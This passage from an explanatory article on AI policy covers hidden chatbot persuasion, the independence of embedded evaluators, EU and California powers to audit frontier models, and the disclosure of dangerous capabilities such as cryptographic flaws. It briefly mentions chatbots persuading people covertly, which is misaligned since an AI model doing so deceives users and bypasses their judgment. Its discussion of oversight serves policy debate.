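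Even so, a small effect can add up across many people. If hidden persuasion moves people by 1 point and open persuasion by 21, hidden persuasion has the same total effect once it reaches 21 times as many people. A popular chatbot could easily reach that many, while few people choose to argue about politics with a machine. A legislature might also ban hidden persuasion for being deceptive, largely regardless of the size of its effect.

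### Who should do the testing

Companies know their models best and can test them before anyone else, but they also profit from finding that a model is safe to sell. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that tests half-heartedly and honestly reports finding nothing could be hard to penalise. According to an open letter to European leaders that Uuk describes, the most demanding European duties also depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter calls for public capacity to check those claims.

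One alternative is to place outsiders inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Embedded evaluators can see internal models and failed experiments that never appear in a company's published results. However, they need the company's agreement to be there, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism.

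The law can give public bodies access to a model without the provider's invitation. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand the same access as the provider's employees, including to the model's parameters, and can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. But finding people to do this work is difficult. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who drafted the code had recommended 100.

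The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on independence, but it may count against the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models, since many of them gained it by working with AI providers.

California has created a class of approved auditors, but for now no developer has to hire one, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered recommendations on mandatory verification and embedded auditors, due in mid-November. Mandatory audits would be most useful if the auditors could choose their own tests. An auditor who only confirms that the company followed its framework would repeat any mistake in the framework, such as a proxy task that doesn't cover the real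 threat.

### When the search finds a dangerous ability

To show that a model can't do something dangerous, testers have to try as hard as they can to make it succeed. If they succeed, they have a working method for causing harm. Research into models' cryptographic abilities has already produced findings of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government about them. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

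The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay in one country or a few companies. If attackers may find the same weakness on their own, keeping it secret protects people only for a while, and that time is best spent fixing it. Software companies often get about 90 days to fix a flaw before the person who found it publishes it. But replacing a widely used encryption method can take years, so a fixed 90-day deadline could do more harm than good.

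The European code allows a company to delay publication by some of its outside evaluators for up to 30 business days, and for longer if publishing the findings would materially increase a systemic risk. That exception is hard to avoid, but it distorts the public record. If a model succeeds at ten of 100 dangerous tasks and evaluators publish only the 90 failures, it will appear to have failed every task. Regulators therefore need the full results even when the public can't have them. SB 53 requires a company that redacts its published safety documents to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the original for five years.
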